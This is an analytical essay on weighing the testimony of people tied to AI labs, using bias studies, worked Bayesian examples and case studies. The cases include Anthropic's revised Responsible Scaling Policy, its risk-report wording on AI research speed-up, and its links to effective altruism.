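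The studies of AI and technology research don't fill this gap, because none of them measures bias in people's judgements of AI labs. Bosten and Kleinberg counted affiliations and took no position on whether those affiliations did any harm. They found that company-linked work made up 35% of papers at EMNLP, one of the field's leading conferences, and 18% at workshops, which could reflect the quality of the work, the preferences of the conferences, or both. Papers written only by company staff were less than 3% of the total, so nearly all of the company-linked papers also had authors from outside industry. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors support their argument with examples, mostly from social media, and don't estimate how much any tie changes a researcher's conclusions. The claim that ties distort judgements of AI labs therefore rests mainly on analogy with law, accounting and medicine. I think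 the analogy is good enough to justify taking ties seriously, but it can't supply a figure for how much they matter.

Better evidence would not be very hard to get. A researcher could copy Murrie's design by giving many AI experts the same risk report and telling some that the lab had hired them and others that a critical nonprofit had. A cheaper study would ask employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to judge the same description of a lab's conduct, with only the company's name changed. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' output before and after they join a company, which would help separate the effect of a job from the kind of person who takes it. Someone could do the same with what people say publicly about a lab before it hires them and after they leave, though this would miss anything they held back because they hoped to be hired.

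## How much to discount a tied person's judgement

Suppose a lab promises outside testers a month with each new model before release, and an employee later says that it kept the promise. The experiments on lawyers, auditors and forensic psychologists suggest that her job may have biased her, but they don't show by how much. A reader deciding how far to believe her could ignore who she is and consider only what she says, or could disregard her altogether, and both of these simple policies have serious defenders.

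### Ignoring the speaker

Logic textbooks have traditionally told students to ignore the speaker. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* explains that they typically treat an attack on the person, or ad hominem, as a fallacy of relevance, even when the attacker alleges a selfish motive. Palomar College's *Ad Hominem* defends this rule on the grounds that "arguments are not decisions". We ask judges to step aside when they have a stake in a case because they decide it for us. But we decide for ourselves whether to accept an argument, so the arguer's interests needn't affect our decision.

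The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman applied the same principle to science. In 1985 his profession was considering a code of ethics, and he feared that it would forbid criticism from people with questionable motives or sponsors. According to Epi Monitor's *SER Presidential Address Stresses Key Role of Criticism* (1985), he told colleagues that they should answer any valid criticism, whatever the critic's motive. His later article in the medical journal *JAMA*, *Conflict of interest. The new McCarthyism in science* (1993), took its title from the American campaign against suspected communists in the 1950s. In a postscript from 2000, he accused the *New England Journal of Medicine* of blacklisting some authors on certain topics. In *Taking on a Conventional Wisdom*, the advocacy group ACSH similarly thinks that news of a study's corporate funding prejudices readers more than it informs them,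 like the evidence that courts keep from juries for that reason.

There is some evidence for this worry. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, gave 439 students unfamiliar scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with a criticism of the research or the researcher, and the students rated their attitude to each claim on a six-point scale. Reading that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer lowered support by 0.59 points, compared with 0.63 for reading that the study had no control group and 0.70 for reading that the scientist had fabricated data. The differences between these three were not statistically significant. But a study with fabricated data provides no evidence, whereas a paid consultant's study may be sound, so the students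 probably discounted the consultant too much.

Attacking the speaker can also take the place of explaining what is wrong with the claim. *If you're going to critique science, be scientific about it* (2025), a guest post on Retraction Watch, complained about an article attacking a study that claimed to link childhood vaccines to developmental disorders. According to the post, the article relied on circumstantial evidence and descriptions of the people involved, and never said what was wrong with the study. The omission is all the stranger because a great deal of better research conflicts with the study's claim, and the article could have used it. A reader who learns only that an author is suspect can't tell whether the next author with the same conclusion is wrong too.

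Critics of Rothman's position have two main replies. The first, which *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* takes from Dennis Thompson, is that rules about conflicts do not assume most doctors or researchers let money sway them. This answers the charge of McCarthyism fairly well, although Barnes's students suggest that readers may still hear an accusation. The second, from the National Academies committee, is that most people who rely on expert work can't assess it themselves.

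Rothman's argument was strongest on criticism. If a critic points out that a study had no control group, readers can check whether she is right, and her motives don't affect the answer. Much of the argument about AI labs can be checked in the same way. If a Google DeepMind employee says that OpenAI's published safety policy contradicts itself, anyone can read the policy to find out.

### Disregarding anyone with a tie

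Some people in medicine have wanted to exclude experts with conflicts of interest entirely. The Association for Psychological Science's *Conflicts and Interests* quotes the view that the cure for public distrust is to employ people who have chosen not to take the money. It contrasts this with the view of Thomas Stossel of Harvard Medical School that concern about conflicts had become a witch hunt.

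Excluding people with ties can suit a journal or panel that has many qualified people to choose from. But for a member of the public trying to find out what happened inside a lab, it would remove most of the people who know, and it would leave very few people on the other side too. *Taking responsibility for health in an epistemically polluted environment* cites the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's point that conflicts of interest typically appear on all sides of a dispute. Opponents of vaccination accuse doctors of serving drug companies' interests, and can point to real scandals, such as prominent researchers putting their names on papers that company staff wrote. A reader who disregards everyone with a known conflict may end up trusting people who have hidden theirs.

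The policy is unfair to the speaker, who can be attacked for taking either side. *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) calls this the Houtlosser Dilemma, after the scholar who pointed it out. In the paper's example, Wilma sits on the board of an American coal company and argues that reports about acid rain exaggerate the problem. Her opponent Bob says that her board position is a reason not to take her argument at face value. But if she had argued that acid rain was a serious problem, Bob could have called her a hypocrite for working in coal. Similarly, critics can call Anthropic employees biased if they defend the company, or ask why they still work there if they criticise it.

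Krabbe and Walton nevertheless think Bob's remark is reasonable, especially if Wilma had kept quiet about her position. It shifts the burden of proof onto her, which she can meet by, for instance, citing an independent agency's investigation. Bob commits a fallacy if he treats his remark as ending the discussion. The extreme version is "poisoning the well", which means claiming that an opponent is so dishonest or partisan that nothing she says could count. Krabbe and Walton consider this always fallacious in a discussion that aims to settle a disagreement, because it leaves the opponent no way to reply.

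They are equally critical of insiders who, as often happens, dismiss outsiders for lacking first-hand knowledge. A grandfather dismisses his grandson's criticism of a distant country's racist government because the boy has never been there. Lab staff do something similar when they tell critics that nobody can judge a release without having seen the internal evidence. A critic's ignorance of that evidence is a fair reason to ask what it shows, but not to dismiss the criticism, particularly when the lab is keeping the evidence private.

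### Arguments and testimony

Most of this disagreement goes away once a reader separates the parts of a case that she can check from the parts she must take on trust. Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, observes that people who give an argument usually ask their audience to accept some of its premises on their say-so. We normally do, because people are generally truthful when they have nothing to gain. If the speaker has a reason to mislead us, we have less reason to accept those premises and may reasonably withhold belief. But Bondy doubts that a speaker's interests could ever weaken the step from premises to conclusion. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* goes further and holds that doubting someone's say-so is a response only to a statement, not to an argument. The two accounts differ mostly in wording, and on both, a tie to a lab affects how far we should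 take a person's word but has hardly any bearing on whether her conclusion follows from her premises.

*How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, a fierce attack on AI evaluators, shows how this works with a critic of the labs. Its author advises ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and he recommends it to donors as an alternative to evaluators. He disclosed this. He argues that evaluations depend on regulations that don't exist. Readers could check that, and commenters replied with a list of laws that included the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. His tie to ControlAI was irrelevant to whether those laws existed. He also wrote that insiders had told him they couldn't criticise AI companies publicly without losing access to their models. Readers can't check this, because they don't know who the insiders were or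 exactly what they said, so his tie matters here, as do any ties the insiders had.

An argument that a reader can check may still mislead her by leaving something out. An OpenAI employee could accurately list five safety tests that a model passed, with the data attached, and not mention a sixth that it failed. A reader who checked the five would not learn about the sixth. When a writer has a tie to the lab, the reader should therefore ask what a critic would have added, even if every sentence is true.

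Doctors face this problem when they read drug trials. *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) asked 269 internists to assess summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no outside funder. The doctors recognised good methods but also marked down company-funded trials whatever their quality. BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012) reported that they were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one with the same methods. Jeffrey Drazen, by then editor of the journal Rothman had accused of blacklisting, took a position close to Rothman's and said that doctors should judge a study by its design and ignore its sponsor.

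A doctor replied on the journal's own blog, in *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), that even an eight-page article can't contain every decision behind a trial. A trial can look rigorous despite a weak comparison drug or unpublished negative studies. That seems right, but it supports a smaller discount for better-controlled trials, because good controls leave a sponsor fewer choices. Kesselheim and colleagues, quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones*, similarly thought scepticism about funding was less appropriate for well-controlled, double-blind trials than for poorly controlled ones, where conflicts may affect researchers' interpretation of the data more.

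It isn't clear that readers usually discount too much. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found no association between disclosing company funding and how reliable they thought an invented trial was. Psychiatrists who took company money or met company representatives found the trial more credible than others did. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* likewise found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on family doctors' confidence. Some readers hardly react to a tie, while others treat it like fraud. Working through a numerical example can help a reader avoid both mistakes.

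### An example with numbers

Suppose a reader thinks a lab is equally likely to have kept or broken a commitment. A reviewer with no ties to the lab says "kept" 90% of the time when the lab kept the commitment and 20% of the time when the lab broke it. A reviewer with a tie says "kept" 98% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

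If there are 100 kept commitments and 100 broken ones, the untied reviewer says "kept" about 90 of the kept ones and 20 of the broken ones. Of those 110 favourable verdicts, 90 are right, so her "kept" should raise the reader's belief that a commitment was kept from 50% to 82%. The tied reviewer gives 98 correct favourable verdicts and 60 wrong ones, so hers should raise it only to 62%. The discount for the tie is the difference, 20 percentage points. The tied reviewer's "kept" is still evidence, because she is more likely to say it when it is true than when it is false.

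An unfavourable verdict, by contrast, is stronger evidence when it comes from the tied reviewer. She says "broken" about 40 of the broken commitments and only 2 of the kept ones, so the chance of a breach when she says it is 40 in 42, or 95%. The untied reviewer says "broken" about 80 of the broken commitments and 10 of the kept ones, so the chance is 80 in 90, or 89%.

| Reviewer | Belief that the lab kept the commitment, after "kept" | Belief that the lab broke it, after "broken" |
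|---|---|---|
| Untied and well informed | 82% | 89% |
| Tied to the lab | 62% | 95% |
| Tied to a rival, with the opposite bias | 95% | 62% |
| Untied but poorly informed, right 60% of the time | 60% | 60% |

How much a reader should discount a tied person's judgement depends on whether it favours the side they are tied to. Someone who discounts everything a lab's employee says by the same amount will believe her too little when she criticises the lab. If she works for a rival instead, her accusations against the lab deserve a discount and her praise of it deserves extra weight.

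The tied reviewer is still the worse source overall. She is right 69% of the time, compared with 85% for the untied reviewer, and she fails to report most breaches. How far to believe her also depends on what the reader believed beforehand. If the lab had a bad record and the reader gave it a 20% chance of having kept the commitment, her "kept" would raise that to just 29%. The 60% rate at which she excuses real breaches is the most important of the invented figures. If it were 40%, her "kept" would raise an even-handed reader's belief to 71%, and if it were 80%, to 55%. Arguments about how much to trust lab employees are largely about this number, although people rarely put them that way.

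### Criticism from the inside

The tied reviewer's "broken" is a statement against interest, a claim that runs against what her tie would favour. It is persuasive because she would rarely say it falsely. In the example, she calls 2% of kept commitments broken. If that rose to 5% and nothing else changed, her "broken" would be exactly as strong evidence of a breach as the untied reviewer's. At 10% it would be weaker, and would imply an 80% chance of a breach.

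Several things could push the figure up. An employee might have a grudge against the manager who made the commitment, be trying to win an internal argument about safety, or have noticed that people admire employees who criticise their employers. A reader can't tell from where she works alone whether she was speaking against her interests, and needs to ask what she lost and gained by the criticism.

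Mild criticism is a particular problem because a tied person can gain credibility from it. Suppose the reviewer says that the lab kept its commitment but announced it clumsily. If she would have been just as likely to complain about the announcement had the lab broken the commitment, her complaint is no evidence either way, and the reader's belief that the lab kept it should stay at 62%. But a reader impressed by her candour may start treating her as untied and move to 82%, so that a minor criticism has raised belief on the important question by 20 points. This can happen without her planning it, because people who want to be fair often look for something to criticise, and a small fault is the easiest to admit.

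It helps to check whether the criticism concerns the point in dispute and whether it was already public. An employee who admits what newspapers have already reported concedes little. Some apparent criticisms are also flattering. "Our model is so capable that it frightens us" may be sincere, but it may also please investors, as METR's estimate of rapid progress at Anthropic could have.

A tied person can still earn credibility. If she has often reported serious breaches even when doing so harmed her own interests, a reader has learned that she excuses fewer of them than other employees do. If she excused 30% of breaches instead of 60%, her verdict of "kept" would raise a reader's belief to 77%, close to the untied reviewer's 82%. A record of only small complaints would not justify this adjustment.

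### Many voices, one source

Suppose three tied reviewers all say "kept". If their errors are independent, all three will say it for about 94 of 100 kept commitments (98% × 98% × 98%) and about 22 of 100 broken ones (60% × 60% × 60%). Belief that the commitment was kept then rises to 81%, almost as high as after one untied reviewer says so. But if all three rely on the same internal memo, they will all be wrong whenever the memo is. Verdicts after the first then add nothing, so belief stays at 62% no matter how many reviewers relied on the memo.

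Real cases usually fall in between. If the reviewers shared a single source half the time and erred independently the other half, three favourable verdicts would raise belief to about 70%. A reader can rarely know the proportion, but she can ask whether the reviewers saw different evidence, and whether any of them could have reached a different conclusion without the others hearing about it first.

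Agreement within a group can also be uninformative if the group selects people who already agree. *Taking responsibility for health* argues that a scientific consensus among people with doctorates would prove little if universities refused doctorates to dissenters. The same goes for agreement among a lab's staff or a campaign group's members, so ten campaigners from one group who condemn a release should count as closer to one voice than ten.

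A tied person's judgement against the lab is much stronger evidence than one in its favour. If the three reviewers judge independently, and two say "kept" while one says "broken", the chance of a breach is about 88%, even though a majority vote would favour "kept".

### Knowledge against bias

The last row of the table describes someone with no tie and little information, who is right 60% of the time. Whether this person says "kept" or "broken", belief in that answer rises to 60%. The tied reviewer's "kept" raises it slightly higher, and her "broken" raises it to 95%. So a biased insider can be more useful than a neutral person who is mostly guessing, and independence alone is not a good reason to believe someone.

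Readers may find this hard to act on, because they seem to notice motives more than competence. Barnes's students read that other scientists considered a researcher sloppy, or that his doctorate came from a university with low standards. Neither criticism had a statistically significant effect, although both are relevant to whether he was right.

Whether a tied person's knowledge outweighs their bias also depends on the question. An engineer at OpenAI is probably the best source on which tests the company ran, and a false answer would be risky because colleagues could contradict it. Whether those tests were enough to justify a release is a matter of judgement, so her knowledge helps less and her role can influence her answer more. A reader can reasonably believe her about the tests but wait for someone else's opinion on the release.

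### Whether critics should argue the issue first

Even people who agree that ties matter disagree about when to bring them up. In *Billionaire philanthropy*, Matrice Jacobine (2024) shared an essay by the philosopher David Thorstad on a forum for effective altruists, and a long argument followed. Thorstad suggested that philanthropists find it hard to criticise the systems that made them rich. He thought effective altruists' social and financial position might help explain why they were unsympathetic to critics who wanted them to work on changing political and economic institutions.

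Richard Chappell, another philosopher, objected that people should argue about the issue itself before accusing anyone of bias. He thought the critics had assumed, without showing, that the changes they favoured would do good, and had then looked for psychological reasons why others disagreed. A commenter called Jason replied that alleging a conflict of interest is kinder than alleging bias, and that people outside philosophy don't normally expect critics to prove that decisions were biased before mentioning a conflict. Chappell answered that allowing this would make intellectual progress impossible, because everyone would spend all day alleging vague conflicts. To show how easy it was, he made one up for Thorstad, saying that a humanities professor among left-wing colleagues would face social pressure not to praise billionaires.

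Jason's best contribution was to compare cases by how much of the reasoning outsiders can check. In chess, the moves are all on the board, so examining them is easier and more informative than asking about the player's interests. A politician may vote on the basis of classified information, so Jason cares a great deal about politicians' conflicts of interest. He put philosophy near chess, and philanthropy somewhere in the middle because donors often can't publish their reasons.

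Where an AI lab falls on this range depends on the question. A published argument that early releases help society adapt is close to the chess case, and Chappell's rule suits it well, because mentioning the author's shares does not answer the argument. Whether a lab kept a promise in private meetings is much closer to the politician's vote. The lab holds the evidence, so a critic who had to settle that question before mentioning the tie might never be able to mention it.

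Chappell also points out that disagreeing with a critic is not evidence of bias unless the critic has independent grounds for being right, and this applies in every case. Someone who says "Anthropic's staff must be biased, or they would see that the company should stop" is assuming what is in dispute, and so is someone who says "people who want Anthropic to stop must be captured by their movement".

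A commenter called titotal complained that critics who do argue the issue get treated like vigilantes as soon as they mention anything else, and pointed out that Thorstad had written around a hundred articles, many of them detailed first-order criticism. Chappell replied that good work on one subject doesn't justify insinuations about another. Both can be right. A critic of a lab does best to identify the particular claim that readers must take on trust, name the tie that bears on it, and argue about everything else directly.

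### Whether living together proves anything

The critic who attacked the evaluators also noted that the head of safety at the US government's AI safety institute had once been a housemate of Anthropic's chief executive, which he considered relevant to the institute's independence. One commenter objected that they had shared a house nine years earlier, and that anyone who thought the official was too friendly to Anthropic should produce evidence about his work. This commenter accepted that the shared house was "Bayesian evidence", but thought it was weak. Another commenter had lived with people he disagreed with, and thought critics should judge people by what they had done.

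The author answered that a counterexample doesn't refute a claim about likelihood. People who choose to live together are more likely than strangers to share views, even though some don't. He is right, and a calculation shows how strong this evidence could be. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people qualified for such a post share a lab's general outlook, and that 6% of those 300 once lived with one of its leaders, compared with 2% of the other 700. That gives 18 former housemates who share the outlook and 14 who don't. Learning that someone is a former housemate would substantially raise the chance that they share the outlook, from 30% to 56%, but it would be nowhere near proof.

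Shared views also don't show that someone's judgement is biased. Two people may agree about AI because they both thought hard about it, and an official may be stricter with a friend's company to avoid suspicion. An argument for bias quickly gets weaker as it relies on more steps. If it needs three independent steps, each with a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 22%. One commenter raised this problem with a critic who had faulted the evaluator Apollo Research partly because two of its founders left for Goodfire, a company he also distrusted.

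The two sides were partly answering different questions. A third commenter argued that evaluators and lab staff belong to "the same big social cluster", with similar beliefs, and that sharing a house was very strong evidence for anyone who wants evaluators from outside it. The shared house settles whether a tie existed, because it was itself the tie. It is weak evidence that the tie distorted a particular decision, and weaker after nine years.

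The author's best argument for still using such evidence was that people conceal their conduct, while their associations are plentiful and harder to fake. He added that one might have predicted that Holden Karnofsky, a funder who had lived in the same house, would later work for Anthropic. Saying afterwards that something was predictable is weak evidence, but the general argument is sound when conduct is hidden. When an official's decisions are public, they are better evidence of his judgement than where he used to live.

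## Concerns about what a lab does and concerns about how it communicates

Concerns about a lab can be object-level, about what it does (for example, releasing a model too early), or meta-level, about how it communicates (for example, letting people rely on a promise it did not mean to keep). An engineer at Anthropic might say that a release was safe, which is an object-level judgement, and that the company was honest about its testing, which is a meta-level one. Her job may affect the two judgements differently.

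People in AI also use "meta-level" in a broader sense. *Object level and Meta level*, an Alignment Forum glossary entry by Langosco and plex, applies it to general principles and arguments about arguments. In its example, citing the greenhouse effect as a reason to care about climate change is an object-level argument, while citing the agreement of most scientists is a meta-level one. "He only says so because he owns shares" is also a meta-level argument in this sense, but it is about the speaker, and people can make it in a dispute about a lab's conduct as easily as in one about its candour.

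### A test for telling them apart

Someone's concern is object-level if they would still have it had the lab acted in the same way but described its actions accurately in advance. Otherwise, it is meta-level.

Suppose OpenAI promises outside testers a month with a new model and then gives them a week. Someone who thinks a week is too short to find dangerous behaviour would object just as much if OpenAI had announced a week from the start. But a tester who turned down other work to keep the month free is objecting to the broken promise, and would have had no complaint if OpenAI had never made it. Many people would have both concerns, and they can judge how much of their anger comes from each by asking how angry they would be if OpenAI had never promised a month.

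"In advance" has to mean before anyone relied on the lab's words. A lab can be candid about its plans by withdrawing a promise before breaking it, but by then people may have spent years acting on the promise.

Good conduct and candour don't always go together, and there are examples of all four combinations.

| | Candid | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound conduct** | Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against weapons misuse in May 2025 and published its reasons | Anthropic's president played down the company's links to effective altruism, which were not wrong in themselves |
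| **Unsound conduct** | Anthropic disclosed that contractors had used its models for 11 months without bioweapon filters | OpenAI and Anthropic made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise them, and concealed the terms |

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that the missing filters affected 133 million exchanges and that Anthropic had downgraded its own verdict from February. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave the company credit for revealing alarming facts it could have kept to itself, though he was assuming that it hadn't left out the worst ones. Such candour lets outsiders see a failure, but the filters were still off for 11 months.

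### A report that was right about the risk

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the dangers of its models, including the danger that AI would speed up AI research too much. METR reviewed that part of the report in November, after reading a private version and other internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

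Brinsa (2026) compared the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate of just under two and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

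The public sentence was not a lie, because Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which made "not yet" its best guess. But a reader could have taken it to mean a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have learned that the company thought the true figure might be above two. This mattered because the models may already have been past the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading its separate, heavily redacted assessment of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her view that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

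If Anthropic had written "roughly two, and possibly more" in August, there would be no complaint about its wording, but someone who thinks no company should be doubling the speed of AI research would be just as worried. METR's agreement that the risk was low is some reassurance about Anthropic's conduct, but it doesn't excuse the wording.

METR had given a similarly divided verdict on Anthropic's February report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accepted the conclusion that risk was very low but criticised the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey, although METR's research suggested that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. The company had also overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could automate research fully. Anthropic may have believed its argument, so the argument wasn't necessarily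 misleading, but readers who trusted the conclusion because of it were right partly by luck.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out which safeguards the company would need before its models reached certain levels of capability. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". In February 2026 Anthropic replaced these commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and regular risk reports with some outside review. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the old policy's benefits and shortcomings. Whether the new policy is wise is an object-level question, separate from the meta-level question of whether Anthropic misled people about the old one.

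*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the fullest defence of the change. Holden Karnofsky works for Anthropic, led the rewriting of the policy and is married to the company's president. Readers should therefore discount his assurances, but they can assess most of his arguments for themselves.

Karnofsky argues that a pause by one company would do little good. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might within two years reach levels at which the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to achieve that in time without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years, and he thinks some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also doubts that a pause would alarm governments. A company may be unable to show that its models are safe long before it can show that they are dangerous. Anthropic had this problem with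 chemical and biological weapons. It strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, but more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Karnofsky's other main argument is that the new policy should make it easier for Anthropic to be honest in its risk reports, because an unwelcome finding now has less drastic consequences. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop. Staff therefore felt great pressure to conclude that it hadn't, though he doesn't think they made any unreasonable calls. The August report is a small test of his prediction. Anthropic wrote it under the new policy and still chose the more reassuring wording, though it might have done worse under the old one.

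Critics reply that the new policy gives up too much. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, fears that "the other labs are worse" will become an excuse for going ahead with almost any model, and that a list of goals will put less pressure on the company than the threat of having to stop. Chris Painter of METR worried that without clear thresholds, danger might rise slowly, with no single moment setting off an alarm. But some of the company's harshest critics agreed that Anthropic had to drop the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called it "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought people should hold the company to account for breaking a promise.

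### Whether people relied on it

Anthropic's defenders point out that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The previous version also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards, but only if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would also have had to admit the overall danger and press the American government to act. But under the new policy, as Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic may be the first to cross such a threshold.

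The company's public statements had encouraged a stronger reading. When it revised the policy in October 2024, its statement (reposted as *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*) said it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Outside analysts also read the policy that way. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place.

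Employees went further in conversation. Habryka says that on more than a dozen occasions they told him the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he adds that they told him to hold Anthropic accountable for it. Readers have to take his word for these conversations, and he has a reputation as a critic to maintain. In a written example, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, replied to a complaint that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. He said that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. His words can be read that way, but few people would have done so at the time.

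The best evidence comes from people whose ties would incline them to defend the company. Karnofsky wrote that it was easy to get the impression of a binding commitment and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Drake Thomas, another employee, wrote that the company and many of its staff had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. Both employees conceded the point in dispute against their own interests, so their statements deserve a good deal of weight, although the backlash had already made the point hard to deny.

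What people did because of the promise is harder to establish. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, asked Thomas whether Anthropic had used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit safety-minded staff, argue for voluntary rules over regulation, and perhaps win investors. Thomas agreed it had played some part in recruitment, but thought talk of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. He expected that some staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, doubted it had weakened regulation, and declined to discuss fundraising. So there is fair evidence that staff and supporters relied on the promise to pause, but the evidence about funders mostly concerns the earlier assurance about the frontier.

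If Anthropic had written in 2023 that it intended to pause but would probably change its mind if rivals raced ahead, it could have acted as it has since without misleading anyone. The policy would have been less impressive, though, and might have attracted fewer recruits. Announcing the change before crossing a threshold was better than waiting, as Mowshowitz acknowledges, but it came too late for people who had joined in 2024 because of the promise.

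Google's purchase of DeepMind may be a comparable case. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, who recalls that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers because Google promised an ethics board, and that Google then broke its promise. If this is right, the offers he turned down give a rough idea of how much Hassabis relied on that promise. Yudkowsky gives no details, and he has a stake in the story because he predicted that companies would break such promises. If his account is accurate, someone who thinks an ethics board would have achieved little could still object to Google promising one and breaking the promise.

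### Anthropic and effective altruism

In 2025 *Wired* asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, about effective altruism. She said she was "not the expert" on it, did not identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism wasn't "a theme of the organization".

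A post on the movement's main online forum listed reasons to find this odd. Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who co-founded one of the movement's largest funders. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign a pledge popular among effective altruists to give away part of their income, and Askell was the 67th. Three of the movement's largest funders had invested in Anthropic early on, and the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that helps govern the company. The writer complained that Amodei and Askell had made strong links sound weak, and was therefore less confident that the company would be honest when the stakes were higher. The writer did not object to the links themselves or to Amodei's rejecting the label.

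This is almost entirely a meta-level concern. If Amodei had said that many people at Anthropic came from the movement but that she no longer used the name, the writer would have had nothing to complain about. Someone who thinks the movement has too much influence over AI would still have an object-level concern, but the writer didn't raise it.

Several people defended her, arguing that the movement's reputation had suffered badly after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of its largest donors, and that a journalist can make anyone look evasive by choosing the right quotations. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist made a similar argument and called the quotations misleading in isolation, but wished the company were less evasive about its links to the movement. Others quoted the couple's wedding website, where the two had described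 themselves as excited about effective altruism. Some readers thought it was unfair to quote the site.

It is for Amodei to say whether she identifies with a movement. Her remark that she is not an expert is harder to defend, though it may have been modesty. Still, an awkward answer about a social label is weak evidence of how Anthropic would report a dangerous model. People often shade the truth about their associations when they would not do so about a serious danger. But anyone could check these links within minutes, and a company that is evasive when it is so easy to catch may be more evasive when nobody can check. Neither inference is strong.

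The critics had ties too. One commenter guessed that people sympathetic to effective altruism held Anthropic shares worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more, some of which might go to the movement's causes. Another replied that this gave the movement a conflict of interest in judging the company, but saw Anthropic's evasiveness about the movement as "more a meta concern". People would have a reason to judge Anthropic leniently if they hoped for future donations, and harshly if they resented being disowned.

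### What insiders know

Insiders have an advantage in judging a lab's conduct because they may know which tests it ran, what it found and which alternatives it rejected. Their advantage is smaller in judging whether the lab misled people, because that depends on what a reasonable listener would have believed, and insiders have usually heard far more than the listener.

The promise to pause is an example. Thomas says no version of the policy made clear what a "commitment" was. Staff filled the gap with what he calls "a bundle of authorial intent and something-like-case-law", along with drafts of future policies. Discussion of something like the 2026 policy was widely accessible to staff as early as January 2025, more than a year before the public saw it. An employee who had followed that discussion would naturally think of the published promises as provisional. That employee could be sincerely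 surprised that outsiders, who had only the published words and whatever employees told them, felt betrayed.

Insiders can sometimes judge better than outsiders which statements a company means seriously. Habryka and Thomas both say that Karnofsky had long described the policy as less binding than his colleagues did, so anyone who asked him would have got a better forecast. (Another commenter disputed that Karnofsky had been consistent, and pointed out that he had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.) But Hubinger was also an insider, and people who listened to him would have got a worse forecast. An outsider in 2024 had no good way of knowing which of them to believe.

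Knowing what Anthropic intended may show whether it lied, was careless or changed its mind, which affects how much to blame it. But if most reasonable readers took a vague sentence as a promise, the sentence misled them, whatever Anthropic meant.

Insiders' private knowledge can excuse a lab's conduct more easily than it can excuse a misleading impression. In a 2024 discussion of *Asks for Anthropic*, a list of requests to the company, one critic complained that people kept answering her criticisms by saying that things "wouldn't seem so bad" if she knew what was happening behind the scenes. That could be a good answer to a criticism of the company's security, because hidden precautions still protect people, but it would usually be a poor answer to a complaint that the company had given the public a false impression, because the public didn't have the hidden information either. The exception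 is when that information shows that the company's statement was true.

Staff often can't correct a false impression even if they want to. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, explained in the same discussion how much work it takes to say anything accurate in public without revealing confidential information. He routinely showed drafts to several colleagues, and thought most staff stayed quiet because people treat any slip as a lie. Another participant replied that Anthropic's plans were hard to defend because they made little sense. Hatfield-Dodds's account is believable, since confidentiality would make public writing difficult even at a company with excellent plans. This difficulty also means that the employees outsiders do hear from are either very careful or unusually willing to argue.

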